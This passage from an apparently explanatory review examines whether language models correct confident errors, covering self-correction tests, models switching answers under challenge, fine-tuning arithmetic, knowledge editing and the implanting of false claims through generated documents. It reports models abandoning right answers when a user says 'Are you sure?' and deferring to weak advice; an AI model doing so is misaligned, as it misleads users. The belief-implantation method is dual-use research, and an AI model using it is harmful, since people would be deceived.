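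Tran came closest to such a test with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its first answers were right. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model kept an error and when it switched to the right answer. In three other models, Tran checked whether the score after the second turn predicted which errors would remain after the model was given the right answer. AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, was .39, .49 and .62, none reliably different from the .5 expected from guessing. But the largest model failed to correct only five or six of its 61 errors, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

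### Asking a model to reconsider

Xu and colleagues showed models questions with the models' own earlier answers, without supplying the right ones. They asked the models to reflect on each answer and to reply "I insist" only if they found nothing to improve. Models insisted more often on errors that the researchers had classed as highly confident than on other errors.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, state its confidence, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second. The model judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct and changed only 27% of those, but it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged.

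Among the errors, the model was less likely to change an answer when its stated confidence was higher (AUROC .66). Ignoring ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one, so the gamma between confidence and changing the answer is about −.31. Answer probability was almost useless for predicting changes (.51). When the model changed an answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and stated confidence did not predict which new answers were right (.52). The same test on Qwen2.5-7B gave .53.

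Metcalfe and Finn found that people's second guesses were more often right after confident errors, but the stated confidence of these two models did not predict which changes would succeed. A probe of their internal activity predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of .61 in Gemma and .68 in Qwen. Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma another model's wrong answers to questions that Gemma could mostly answer. When Gemma rejected these answers, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time. Success seems to have depended mainly on whether the model had learned the answer.

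The length of the reply matters too. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a limit of 96 tokens for the reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its errors on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and abandoned 8.4% of its right answers. With a limit of 1,024, it corrected 43.2% of its errors and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. The model had answered 66% of the questions correctly at first, so the longer replies raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, gaining 14.7 from corrected errors and losing 9.0 from abandoned right answers. The shorter replies lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points.

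This repair rate is far higher than the one Tran found without supplying an answer, but the tasks were very different. Tran asked for brief answers to trivia questions, and writing more can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, such as who won a prize. On exam questions, a second attempt at the reasoning often helps, and having only four options makes a lucky switch more likely. Lee examined how confidence related to abandoning right answers, but not to correcting wrong ones. The probability Qwen3-4B assigned to a right answer predicted whether the model would abandon it (AUROC .80 with long replies), although it still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers with a probability of at least .9.

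### Advice that contradicts the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that offered models an alternative to their first answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then told it which latitude another model had chosen and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented the other model, so they could vary both details freely. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it gave its answer, rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

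The more confident Gemma was, the less often it changed its answer. When the advice contradicted an answer that the researchers had hidden from the model, Gemma nearly always switched below a certain level of confidence and rarely switched above it. The switching rate fell below half at a confidence of .77 when the adviser was described as 50% accurate, .92 when described as 60% accurate, and .96 when described as 70% accurate.

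These levels are too high. With two options, a model that weighed the evidence correctly would switch only when its own confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the levels should have been .5, .6 and .7. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information about which option is correct, yet the model usually switched to that adviser's answer unless it was quite sure of its own.

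Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it. After contradictory advice, it switched 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, and the tendency to stick with it disappeared.

The finding that confident answers resist contradiction does not rule out hypercorrection, even though it looks like the reverse. The analysis combined errors with right answers, and the researchers had chosen questions that the model would get right about three-quarters of the time. Metcalfe and Eich's students also held on to confident right answers while correcting confident errors, and combining all their answers could have hidden those corrections. To test for hypercorrection, the researchers would have to analyse the errors separately.

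*Feedback Friction* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that confidence explains why models resist correction. It reports that models, including some very large ones, fail to make full use of outside feedback. It rules out confidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but offers no definitive explanation.

A model that changes its answer has not necessarily weighed what it was told. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When the answer should have changed, the models were right 93.1% of the time on average. When the chosen candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time,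 or 74.5% if they wrote out brief reasoning. An experimenter who challenges only wrong answers could easily mistake this readiness to change for good judgment, so a fair test must also challenge right ones.

### Supplying relevant passages

Xu and colleagues also gave models twenty relevant passages with each TriviaQA question. The table shows errors as a percentage of all questions, with confident errors identified by answer probability.

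| Model | Confident errors: before, after | Reduction | Other errors: before, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3, 2.6 | 64.7% | 21.5, 6.9 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3, 2.7 | 67.8% | 31.6, 9.7 | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.6, 4.1 | 71.8% | 31.5, 14.2 | 55.1% |

In two of the models, confident and other errors fell by almost the same proportion, and in Mistral confident errors fell further. The passages removed the disadvantage that confident errors had in the reflection test. However, Xu and colleagues compared totals rather than tracking individual errors, so a confident error that became an unsure one would lower the first total and raise the second. The prompt also left out the model's earlier answer, so the model was producing a new answer instead of revising its earlier one.

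Tran's experiments with retrieved text suggest why confidence made so little difference. A single retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the right answer, and 2% to 12% if it did not. Sentences without the answer also turned between 22% and 70% of four models' correct answers into wrong ones. If the passages in Xu's test contained the answer about as often for confident errors as for others, the reductions should be similar.

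A corrected model can still occasionally return to a familiar wrong answer. Mouchon told two models that Mont Blanc is 4,806 metres high, instead of their usual 4,810. Both went back to their usual figure within the same conversation, although they accepted two other corrections. Both gave the new figure when separate software stored the correction and inserted it into the prompt, with an instruction that it overrode what the model already knew. The test had only these three items, far too few to show that the models reverted because they were confident. The software also allowed a model to answer 99% of questions about the fifty facts after the conversation had been cleared, but it kept the facts in an external memory and did not change the model's weights.

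### Why training could give a different result

When models aren't given the right answer, they tend to keep the errors they state or hold with more confidence. When they are given it, there is no consistent evidence that confident errors are harder or easier to correct. Giving the answer is closer to the human experiments, in which people always saw it, but it also lets models succeed by copying.

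After fine-tuning, the model is tested without the correction in its prompt, so it must produce "the tilt of the Earth's axis" from the question alone. A model might accept a correction at once in conversation but need many training steps before it gives the right answer unprompted. It might also reject a user's correction about the height of Mont Blanc but learn the height easily from training.

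An ordinary fine-tuning example also doesn't include the model's earlier answer. Gemma's tendency to keep its own answer when that answer was visible, which disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, therefore has no obvious counterpart in training.

How a model reacts to criticism depends partly on its training. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may give too much weight to contradiction because developers train them on human preferences, which can reward deference. A developer could make a chatbot more stubborn or more compliant when told it is wrong without changing the rule by which gradient descent adjusts its weights.

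## What the arithmetic of training predicts

Gradient descent follows a fixed rule, so we can calculate some of what fine-tuning will do to a confident error before running any experiment. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradient becomes very large when the training target contradicts an answer the model is sure of, which the paper calls a "confident conflict". The gradient on the logits does grow with the error, but only up to a fixed limit, and a larger gradient does not mean that the right answer overtakes the wrong one sooner. The calculation therefore only partly supports the prediction that language models should show hypercorrection because bigger errors produce bigger gradients and so better corrections.

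### How hard training pushes each answer

To keep the calculation simple, treat every possible answer as a single token with a logit of its own. Write z_j for the logit of answer j, p_j for its probability, and r for the right answer. The cross-entropy loss is then

loss = −log p_r = −z_r + log(sum of e^(z_j) over all answers).

Differentiating this with respect to each logit gives

- p_r − 1 for the right answer;
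- p_j for each wrong answer j.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write both results as a single vector, the model's probabilities minus the target, where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so a step with a learning rate of 1 raises the right answer's logit by 1 − p_r and lowers each wrong answer's logit by p_j.

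Suppose a model has only two possible answers to the question about the seasons, and assigns a probability of .95 to "distance from the Sun" and .05 to "tilt of the axis". The training step lowers the first logit by .95 and raises the second by .95. With probabilities of .60 and .40, it would move each logit by .60.

No logit can move by more than 1 in such a step, however wrong the model is. But the margin that training has to close, which is the difference between the two answers' logits, can be arbitrarily large. This margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the answers' probabilities.

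| Probability of the wrong answer | Loss | Push on each logit | Wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 0.92 | .60 | 0.41 |
| .95 | 3.00 | .95 | 2.94 |
| .9999 | 9.21 | .9999 | 9.21 |

As the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises from .60 to .95, the push grows by 58% and the lead becomes seven times as large. From .95 to .9999, the push grows by only 5%, while the lead triples. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the loss as log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the right answer. When m is far below zero, the loss rises by about 1 each time m falls by 1. The push depends on this rate, so it hardly changes even though the loss can grow without limit.

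### A race between two answers

How long does it take to correct each error? Let g be the wrong answer's lead. Training lowers one logit by p(wrong) and raises the other by the same amount, so g falls at twice that rate. If the steps are small, the change is smooth:

dg/dt = −2 × p(wrong) = −2 / (1 + e^(−g)).

One unit of time here is any number of small steps whose learning rates add up to 1, such as a thousand steps at .001. The two answers tie when g reaches zero, and integrating from the starting lead down to that point gives

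time to correct = (g + 1 − e^(−g)) / 2.

A wrong answer to which the model gives a probability of .95 takes 1.95 units of training to correct, and one at .60 takes 0.37. When training has corrected the second, the first still has a probability of .91.

The confident error is always corrected later than the unsure one, because the speed of correction depends only on the current lead. Its probability takes about 1.58 units to fall to .60, where the unsure error began, and then follows the same path 1.58 units late. If training stops after one unit, it will have corrected every error whose probability started below about .78 and none that started above, so gamma will be −1, the opposite of hypercorrection.

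The larger push does speed up correction of the confident error a little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, a loss that lacks the factor of 1 − p_r that weakens the push as the model improves. With only two answers, the push from this loss is constant, and the confident error would take 1.47 units to correct and the unsure one 0.20. That is about seven times as long, compared with about five times under cross-entropy.

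The original guess also looks better if we measure the fall in loss. In the first 0.37 units, the loss falls by 0.64 for the confident error and by 0.22 for the unsure one. A researcher who tracked only the loss would conclude that the model was learning more from the confident error, even though the model was still giving the wrong answer.

### When the right answer starts from the same place

With only two possible answers, the right one is necessarily less probable when the model is confidently wrong than when it is unsure. A real model spreads its probability over many answers, so the right answer can start with the same probability in both cases, say .01. In the confident case, one wrong answer has .95 and many others share the remaining .04. In the unsure case, the leading wrong answer has .20 and many others share .79. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), when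 the target's probability is fixed, entropy is lowest if one other answer has all the remaining probability and highest if the other answers share it equally. The confident case is close to the first extreme, and the unsure case is much nearer the second.

In both cases, the loss is now 4.61 and the push on the right answer is 0.99. The gradient is larger in the confident case, as Diao and colleagues say, but only by about a third. Its length across all the logits is 1.37, compared with 1.01 in the unsure case.

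The correction time has no simple formula with this many answers, but one can estimate it by following the logits in small steps. The figures below assume there are so many minor answers that training barely changes the logit of any one of them.

| After 2.75 units of training | Confident error | Unsure error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | .40 | .13 |
| Original wrong answer | .45 | .12 |
| All other answers | .15 | .75 |

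The right answer becomes the most likely one after about 2.9 units in the confident case and 2.7 in the unsure one. At 2.75 units, greedy decoding therefore still produces the error in the confident case but gives the right answer in the unsure one. With sampling, the model answers correctly 40% of the time in the confident case and 13% in the unsure one. Tests of the same model at this point could therefore show opposite effects, depending on the decoding method.

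The right answer rises faster when one wrong answer has almost all the probability, because pushing that answer down frees a lot of probability for the right one. When the probability is spread thinly over many wrong answers, training lowers each one only slightly, and the right answer has to rise almost entirely through its own logit. The right answer takes about 3.2 units to reach a probability of .50 in the confident case and about 5.5 in the unsure one.

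The order under greedy decoding is less stable. The next table uses the same starting probabilities as the earlier comparison of unlike questions, where the wrong answers start at .90 and .20.

| Wrong answer starts at | Right answer starts at | Units until the right answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | .08 | 1.7 |
| .90 | .0001 | 6.1 |
| .20 | .18 | 0.1 |
| .20 | .0001 | 6.8 |

Training corrects the unsure error first when both right answers start at .01, but the confident error first when both start at .0001. The starting probability of the right answer has a much larger effect than confidence does in either case. A confident error whose right answer starts at .08 takes a quarter as long to correct as an unsure one whose right answer starts at .0001. If a model's confident errors tend to be about subjects it partly knows, and its unsure errors about subjects it knows nothing about, fine-tuning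 would produce hypercorrection for that reason alone. If many of its unsure errors are near ties, like the one in the third row, fine-tuning would instead correct the unsure errors sooner.

There is good experimental evidence that a head start matters. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue. (The code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251.) Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code, even if greedy decoding gave the wrong code.

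The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn the codes it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn the others. Codes that had appeared in at least a tenth of the samples took only 1.0. After 20 passes, the model knew 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. Latent knowledge still more than doubled the rate of learning after the researchers controlled for how well known the terms were, using how often the terms and codes appeared in medical papers and how many diseases the catalogue linked to each term. The results support the calculation about the right answer, but they don't test the one about confidence, because the researchers did not measure how strongly the model held its wrong codes.

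### What the calculation leaves out

**Shared weights.** In the calculation, training moves each logit independently and affects only one question. In a real model, the same weights produce every logit for every question. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of a small step with the formula

change in log-probabilities ≈ −(learning rate) × A × K × G.

G is the vector of probabilities minus targets for the training example. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much updating the weights on one example changes the logits of another. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The calculations above in effect assume that K leaves every push unchanged.

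If K differs between questions, a confident error can be corrected before an unsure one. A model might adjust its answers more readily on a subject it has seen often, so that the same gradient moves the logits further. In the two-answer model, an error held at .95 would have to move more than five times as readily as one held at .60 to be corrected first. K can also link the two answers to a single question. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" depend on many of the same weights, training on "Canberra" may also push "Sydney" up, so that the wrong answer falls more slowly than its gradient suggests.

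Ren and Sutherland found effects of this kind when they fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the probabilities of answers they were not training on. Rewordings of the trained answer became more probable at first, then less. Strings of random words became less probable throughout. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more probable, and the researchers suggest this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another. A test for the return of errors should therefore also look for wrong answers that come from the correction data.

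Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends this analysis by comparing G to a force that the other two terms shape. In classification experiments, the predictions for difficult examples followed a zig-zag path during training, unlike the direct path in the two-answer model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that K can also change as the network adapts, and stays nearly fixed only in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. Ren and Sutherland rely on the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on others is roughly stable, which they checked in language models.

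Surprising examples can also have side effects that the size of the update doesn't explain. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing a keyword. After learning from one text that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also wrote that polluted water can be vermilion. The less probable a keyword was before training, the more it spread to other contexts, and it spread little if its probability was above about .001.

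The initial push is almost the same for a word with a probability of .001 as for one at .00001, but the less probable word has much further to rise. Sun and colleagues tested whether the spread grew in step with how well the model learned the text. It did in Google's PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they could not explain the mechanism. They measured surprise by the low probability of the new word, which is not the same as high confidence in a different one.

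Most answers have several tokens, and each has its own gradient. Suppose a model's answer is "the distance from the Sun" and the target is "the tilt of the Earth's axis". Training hardly affects "the", because the model already gives it a high probability. The conflict is at "tilt". By the time the model has been given "the tilt of the Earth's", "axis" is already likely, so training changes it little. The probability of the whole answer can therefore be a poor guide to how strong the conflict is at the token where the two answers diverge.

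Ren and Sutherland account for this by adding up the effects of all the tokens in the training answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses their formula but analyses only the first token to keep the problem manageable, which would miss the conflict in this example. Also, during training the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, but in a test it continues from whatever it has written, so a single uncorrected token can lead it back to the old answer.

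Developers rarely use plain gradient descent. They usually use Adam, an adaptive optimiser that rescales the update for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that Adam performs much like sign descent, a simpler method that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

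If sign descent acted directly on the logits, it would remove any advantage of a bigger gradient. The two-answer errors would take 1.47 and 0.20 units to correct, the same as under the negative log-odds. In the example where the right answer starts at .01 in both cases, its probability would stay equal across the two cases throughout training, so the contrast between .40 and .13 would disappear. The right answer would become the most probable answer after 1.5 units in the unsure case and 2.3 in the confident one. This exaggerates what Adam does, because Adam acts on shared weights and averages its gradients over many examples. Still, the choice of optimiser could change the result of a hypercorrection experiment.

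In the two-answer model, the measured effect of confidence depends on when training stops. After one unit of training, only the error held at .60 has been corrected, so gamma is −1. After three units, the error held at .95 has been corrected too, and accuracy no longer differs. The right answers still have different probabilities, about .70 for the confident error and .83 for the unsure one, so the confident error's correction can weaken less before the old answer returns. A developer who drops each question from training as soon as the model gets it right would remove most of that difference, but would also leave both right answers only slightly more probable than the old ones.

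### The human explanations in a model's terms

Surprise, the usual explanation of hypercorrection in people, has a counterpart in the loss. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Shannon surprise is −log of the probability someone gave to what they then observed, which for a training example is the cross-entropy loss. State prediction error is 1 minus that probability, which is the push on the right answer. Both measures rank events in the same order. But Shannon surprise has no upper limit, while state prediction error can't exceed 1, so anyone who uses Shannon surprise to predict the speed of learning will expect too much from confident errors.

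Neither definition depends on how the rest of the probability was distributed. When the right answer starts at .01, both give the same value whether the model had .95 or .20 on one wrong answer, although a person would presumably be more surprised in the first case. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that squared error, another of the definitions, includes a term for confidence. It equals the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits, which is 1.88 for the confident error and 1.02 for the unsure one. Squared error may be the closest match to what psychologists mean by surprise. With plain gradient descent, a larger squared error goes with a faster initial fall in the loss, but not necessarily with an earlier change in the model's leading answer.

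Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of the extra attention that people pay to surprising feedback, because the learning rate doesn't depend on how surprising an example is. A developer could raise the learning rate for confident errors, but in the two-answer model the rate would have to be more than five times as high to correct the error held at .95 before the one held at .60.

In a model, knowledge of the subject corresponds to the starting probability of the right answer, or its rank among the alternatives. A right answer that already ranks second is like a person's good second guess. Both the calculation and the medical codes suggest that prior knowledge could predict corrections in fine-tuning better than confidence does, as it did for the students in Sitzman and colleagues' study.

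Metcalfe and Eich propose that people check feedback against what else they know. The loss includes no such check, because it contains no information about whether the target is true. Given the same starting probabilities, the calculation predicts that replacing a true answer with a false one, such as "Paris" with "Lyon", takes exactly as long as replacing a false answer with a true one. Any difference would have to come from the shared weights, because a true answer is more likely to agree with other things the model has learned. Only experiments on real models can show how large that difference is.

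## Fine-tuning and editing experiments that vary how strongly the old answer is held

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on right answers and compared how often it corrected its confident errors with how often it corrected its unsure ones. Some researchers have fine-tuned models on right answers without comparing errors by confidence. Others have compared errors by confidence but trained the models to say "I don't know". Most editing experiments replace true answers with false ones.

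### Training on the right answers

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. They fine-tuned open models on ten datasets until the loss levelled off, then turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions and asked each question several times. For 15.3% of the examples on average, the models still chose the right option in fewer than a fifth of their attempts.

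One of the five causes the researchers propose is that the model already held a different answer firmly. To find such cases, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option before fine-tuning, and flagged wrong choices whose probability was above a set level. They write that "high-confidence errors tend to resist correction during fine-tuning". But they assume this resistance without measuring it, since they do not compare how often fine-tuning corrected the flagged errors with how often it corrected the others.

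They did test a remedy. They gathered reference material on the flagged questions, such as Wikipedia articles, continued the model's pretraining on this material mixed with general text, and then fine-tuned it as usual. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC, a set of school science questions, flagged errors fell from 12.3% to 8.8% and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.9%. Across four models and four datasets, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. These gains don't show that confidence had been the obstacle, because training on more material about a subject would probably also reduce errors made with low confidence.

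Ignorance was an obstacle to learning. Xue and colleagues selected facts from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that the model seemed not to know at all. Fine-tuning for ten passes instead of two raised the share it learned from 65.3% to only 66.8%, whereas pretraining on background material before fine-tuning raised it to 82.1%. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) likewise reports that models are slow to learn fine-tuning examples that contain new facts. If a model's unsure errors are mostly about subjects it knows little about, this slowness would favour hypercorrection, while any added difficulty in correcting confident errors would work against hypercorrection.

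Researchers could look for hypercorrection in data they already have. The model that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained on medical codes got only 71.9% of them right after 20 passes, leaving plenty of errors to compare. They checked the samples taken before training only for the right code. If they also counted how often the most common wrong code appeared, they would have a measure of agreement for each error and could calculate gamma without further training. Medical codes may not be ideal for this, because a model probably repeats few wrong codes consistently.

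### How common confident errors are

Xu and colleagues did compare errors by confidence. They call an error a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its correct answers. The table gives their results for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with confidence measured by answer probability.

| Model | TriviaQA: questions wrong | Share of those errors that were confident | Natural Questions: questions wrong | Share of those errors that were confident |
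|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 61.8% | 27.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 31.7% | 68.1% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 31.7% |

The two largest models made fewer errors than the smaller models from the same families, but a larger share of their errors were confident. When the researchers averaged three measures of confidence (answer probability, agreement and P(True)) instead of relying on one, they still classed between 17% and 44% of these models' TriviaQA errors as confident.

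However, the threshold for a confident error is lower for a model that assigns lower probabilities to its correct answers, so the same answer probability could count as confident in one model and unsure in another. This is reasonable for comparing errors within a model, but it makes comparisons between models harder to interpret.

A model's confidence also depends on its stage of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models, which have only been pretrained, with the same models after the post-training that turns them into chatbots. On 22,267 factual questions, each base model made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. After post-training, many more of the wrong answers had probabilities of .95 or above. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from .017 to .264.

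All the models in Xu's table are chatbots, so some of their confident errors may be answers that the base model gave with low confidence and that post-training made more probable. Such an error might be easier to correct than one that appeared many times in the pretraining data, even if both had a probability of .95. Measuring the base model's confidence as well would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

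### Training models to say "I don't know"

Xu and colleagues report that delusions are "significantly harder to override through fine-tuning". They trained three models for two passes on refusal-training data built from 10,000 questions in TriviaQA's training set, with "I don't know" as the target for 10% to 90% of the examples, and then counted refusals on test questions.

In all 54 comparisons, covering three models, two test sets and nine proportions of refusals, the trained models refused confident errors less often than other errors. The next table shows some of these results. Each cell gives the refusal rate for confident errors, then for other errors. The "before training" column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers told the original models to answer "I don't know" if they lacked the information.

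| Model and test set | Before training | Trained with 10% refusals | Trained with 50% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 4.3%, 18.8% | 21.7%, 43.9% | 72.7%, 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 5.8%, 13.8% | 45.4%, 70.0% | 76.7%, 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 15.0%, 32.2% | 61.9%, 83.0% | 84.2%, 96.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 6.1%, 21.4% | 36.6%, 63.0% | 84.4%, 94.7% |

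The gap existed before training, and the change in the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) gives no consistent sign that confident errors were harder to shift. Odds allow a fairer comparison than percentage points because the two groups started from such different levels. For Llama on TriviaQA, training with 10% refusals multiplied the odds by 6.2 for confident errors and by 3.4 for other errors. For Mistral, the figures were 8.9 and 6.3. In the remaining two rows, the odds rose slightly more for other errors (14.6 against 13.5 for Llama and 10.3 against 9.2 for Qwen). The rows split the same way when half the examples were refusals.

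This calculation has a weakness, because Xu and colleagues do not state which prompt they used to test the trained models. If they used their ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention refusing, both groups started with a refusal rate of zero, since a question counts as an error only if the model answered it. Training would then have raised the refusal rate less for confident errors than for the other errors. Even so, the results before training suggest that the models were already closer to refusing the other errors, so the same amount of training would make them refuse more of those.

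A more basic problem is that the models had not trained on the test questions, so the experiment measured how far refusing spread to new questions, not whether training could override a particular error. The training questions marked "I don't know" were largely ones the model was unsure about, so a model could do well by learning to refuse whenever it was unsure. It would then keep most of its confident errors, because it is confident in them, as it is in its right answers. The same result could appear even if training directly on the confident errors would easily override every one of them.

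When half the examples were refusals, Llama also refused many questions it had been answering correctly. It refused 56.9% of all TriviaQA questions, although it had originally got only 28.8% wrong, which implies that it refused roughly 45% of the questions it had been getting right. When 90% of the examples were refusals, it refused nearly everything, and the gap between confident and other errors shrank to three points.

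The experiment provides little evidence about learning right answers, because the starting probability of the right answer makes no difference when the target is "I don't know". The researchers also did not train the models on anything else afterwards to see whether the old errors returned.

### Making an error stronger on purpose

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues came close to a cleaner design. They trained models on questions about fictional entities, for which a model has no earlier answer, and mixed in wrong answers. They made 20 wrong answers for each question and varied how many were identical, from a quarter to all. When more of the wrong answers were identical, confident errors rose faster as the share of wrong data grew.

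An experimenter can control the strength of an error by changing how often the same wrong answer appears while keeping the question the same. The next step would be to train each version of the model on the right answer and see which one corrects the error first. Xu and colleagues did not do this because they were studying how confident errors form.

Some confident errors appeared even when all the training answers were right. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer matched the error. When the researchers removed such examples and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of questions. A model may thus be confident in an answer that was never paired with the question in training, because that answer was paired with many similar questions. Correcting the error may then require training the model to distinguish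 the question from similar ones, and raising the probability of the correct answer might not do that.

### Early studies of difficult edits

Researchers who edit models have asked why some facts are harder to replace than others. Two studies from 2024 gave early answers.

In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) looked at the probability of the new answer. They call a new fact more "perplexing" the lower the probability the model gives it before the edit. For instance, reclassifying cats as plants is meant to be more perplexing than reclassifying the British Shorthair, a breed of cat, as a dog.

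They edited three older models, GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and compared the negative log-probability of each new answer before and after the edit. A positive correlation means that answers less probable before the edit tended to remain less probable after it. CounterFact is a standard collection of counterfactual edits, and the researchers wrote the category edits themselves. The table gives the range of correlations across the three models.

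| Editing method | CounterFact | Category edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | .16 to .48 | .45 to .89 |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | .20 to .32 | .76 to .89 |
| ROME (computes a change to one stored fact) | .06 to .29 | .08 to .17 |
| MEMIT (does this for many facts at once) | .08 to .64 | −.02 to .58 |

The correlations show that a new answer that starts out improbable often remains at a disadvantage after editing, particularly with methods that use gradient descent. This agrees with the calculation that a right answer takes longer to overtake the wrong one if it starts out less probable. But the correlations don't prove that edits raise the log-probability of improbable answers less, because the correlation would be 1 even if an edit raised every new answer's log-probability by the same amount.

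Ge and colleagues also tested whether the probability of the old answer was linked to the success of an edit, and found no significant link. This finding is their most relevant to hypercorrection, but they describe the analysis as an early effort and give no figures for it.

In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "stubborn knowledge" for facts that a model keeps after an edit, either because it is too confident in the old answer or because it is not confident enough in the new one. They made their edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights. For four examples, they report the logits of each answer's first token, from which readers can calculate the old answer's lead.

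| Old answer → new answer | Old answer's lead before edit | Lead after edit | Did the edit work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Italian | 9.8 | −0.3 | Yes |
| United (States) → Bulgaria | 11.1 | −6.3 | Yes |
| Europe → Australia | 13.7 | 4.6 | No |
| French → English | 7.1 | 0.5 | No |

The edit failed where the old answer had the smallest initial lead, but succeeded in two cases where the lead was larger. Four hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that the initial lead alone doesn't determine whether an edit succeeds. They also show the problem with calling any answer that survives an edit "stubborn", which describes the failure without explaining it.

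In many failures, the new answer was only slightly less probable than the old one. Bi and colleagues therefore changed the decoding to favour tokens that became more probable when the prompt included the new fact. On questions that depended on edited facts, this raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 63.8% to 84.6%.

### Overwriting basic knowledge

Later work used far more training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models treat false claims as if they had learned them in pretraining. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then used another model to turn the description into news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the training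 data included about 20 million tokens on a single claim.

They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, in four groups.

| Group | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | A reported fact |
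| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The trained models usually repeated the false claims and used them in related tasks. The researchers then told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, asked it to find the mistake in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The models stuck to most of the claims through these challenges, but they gave up the egregious ones much more easily.

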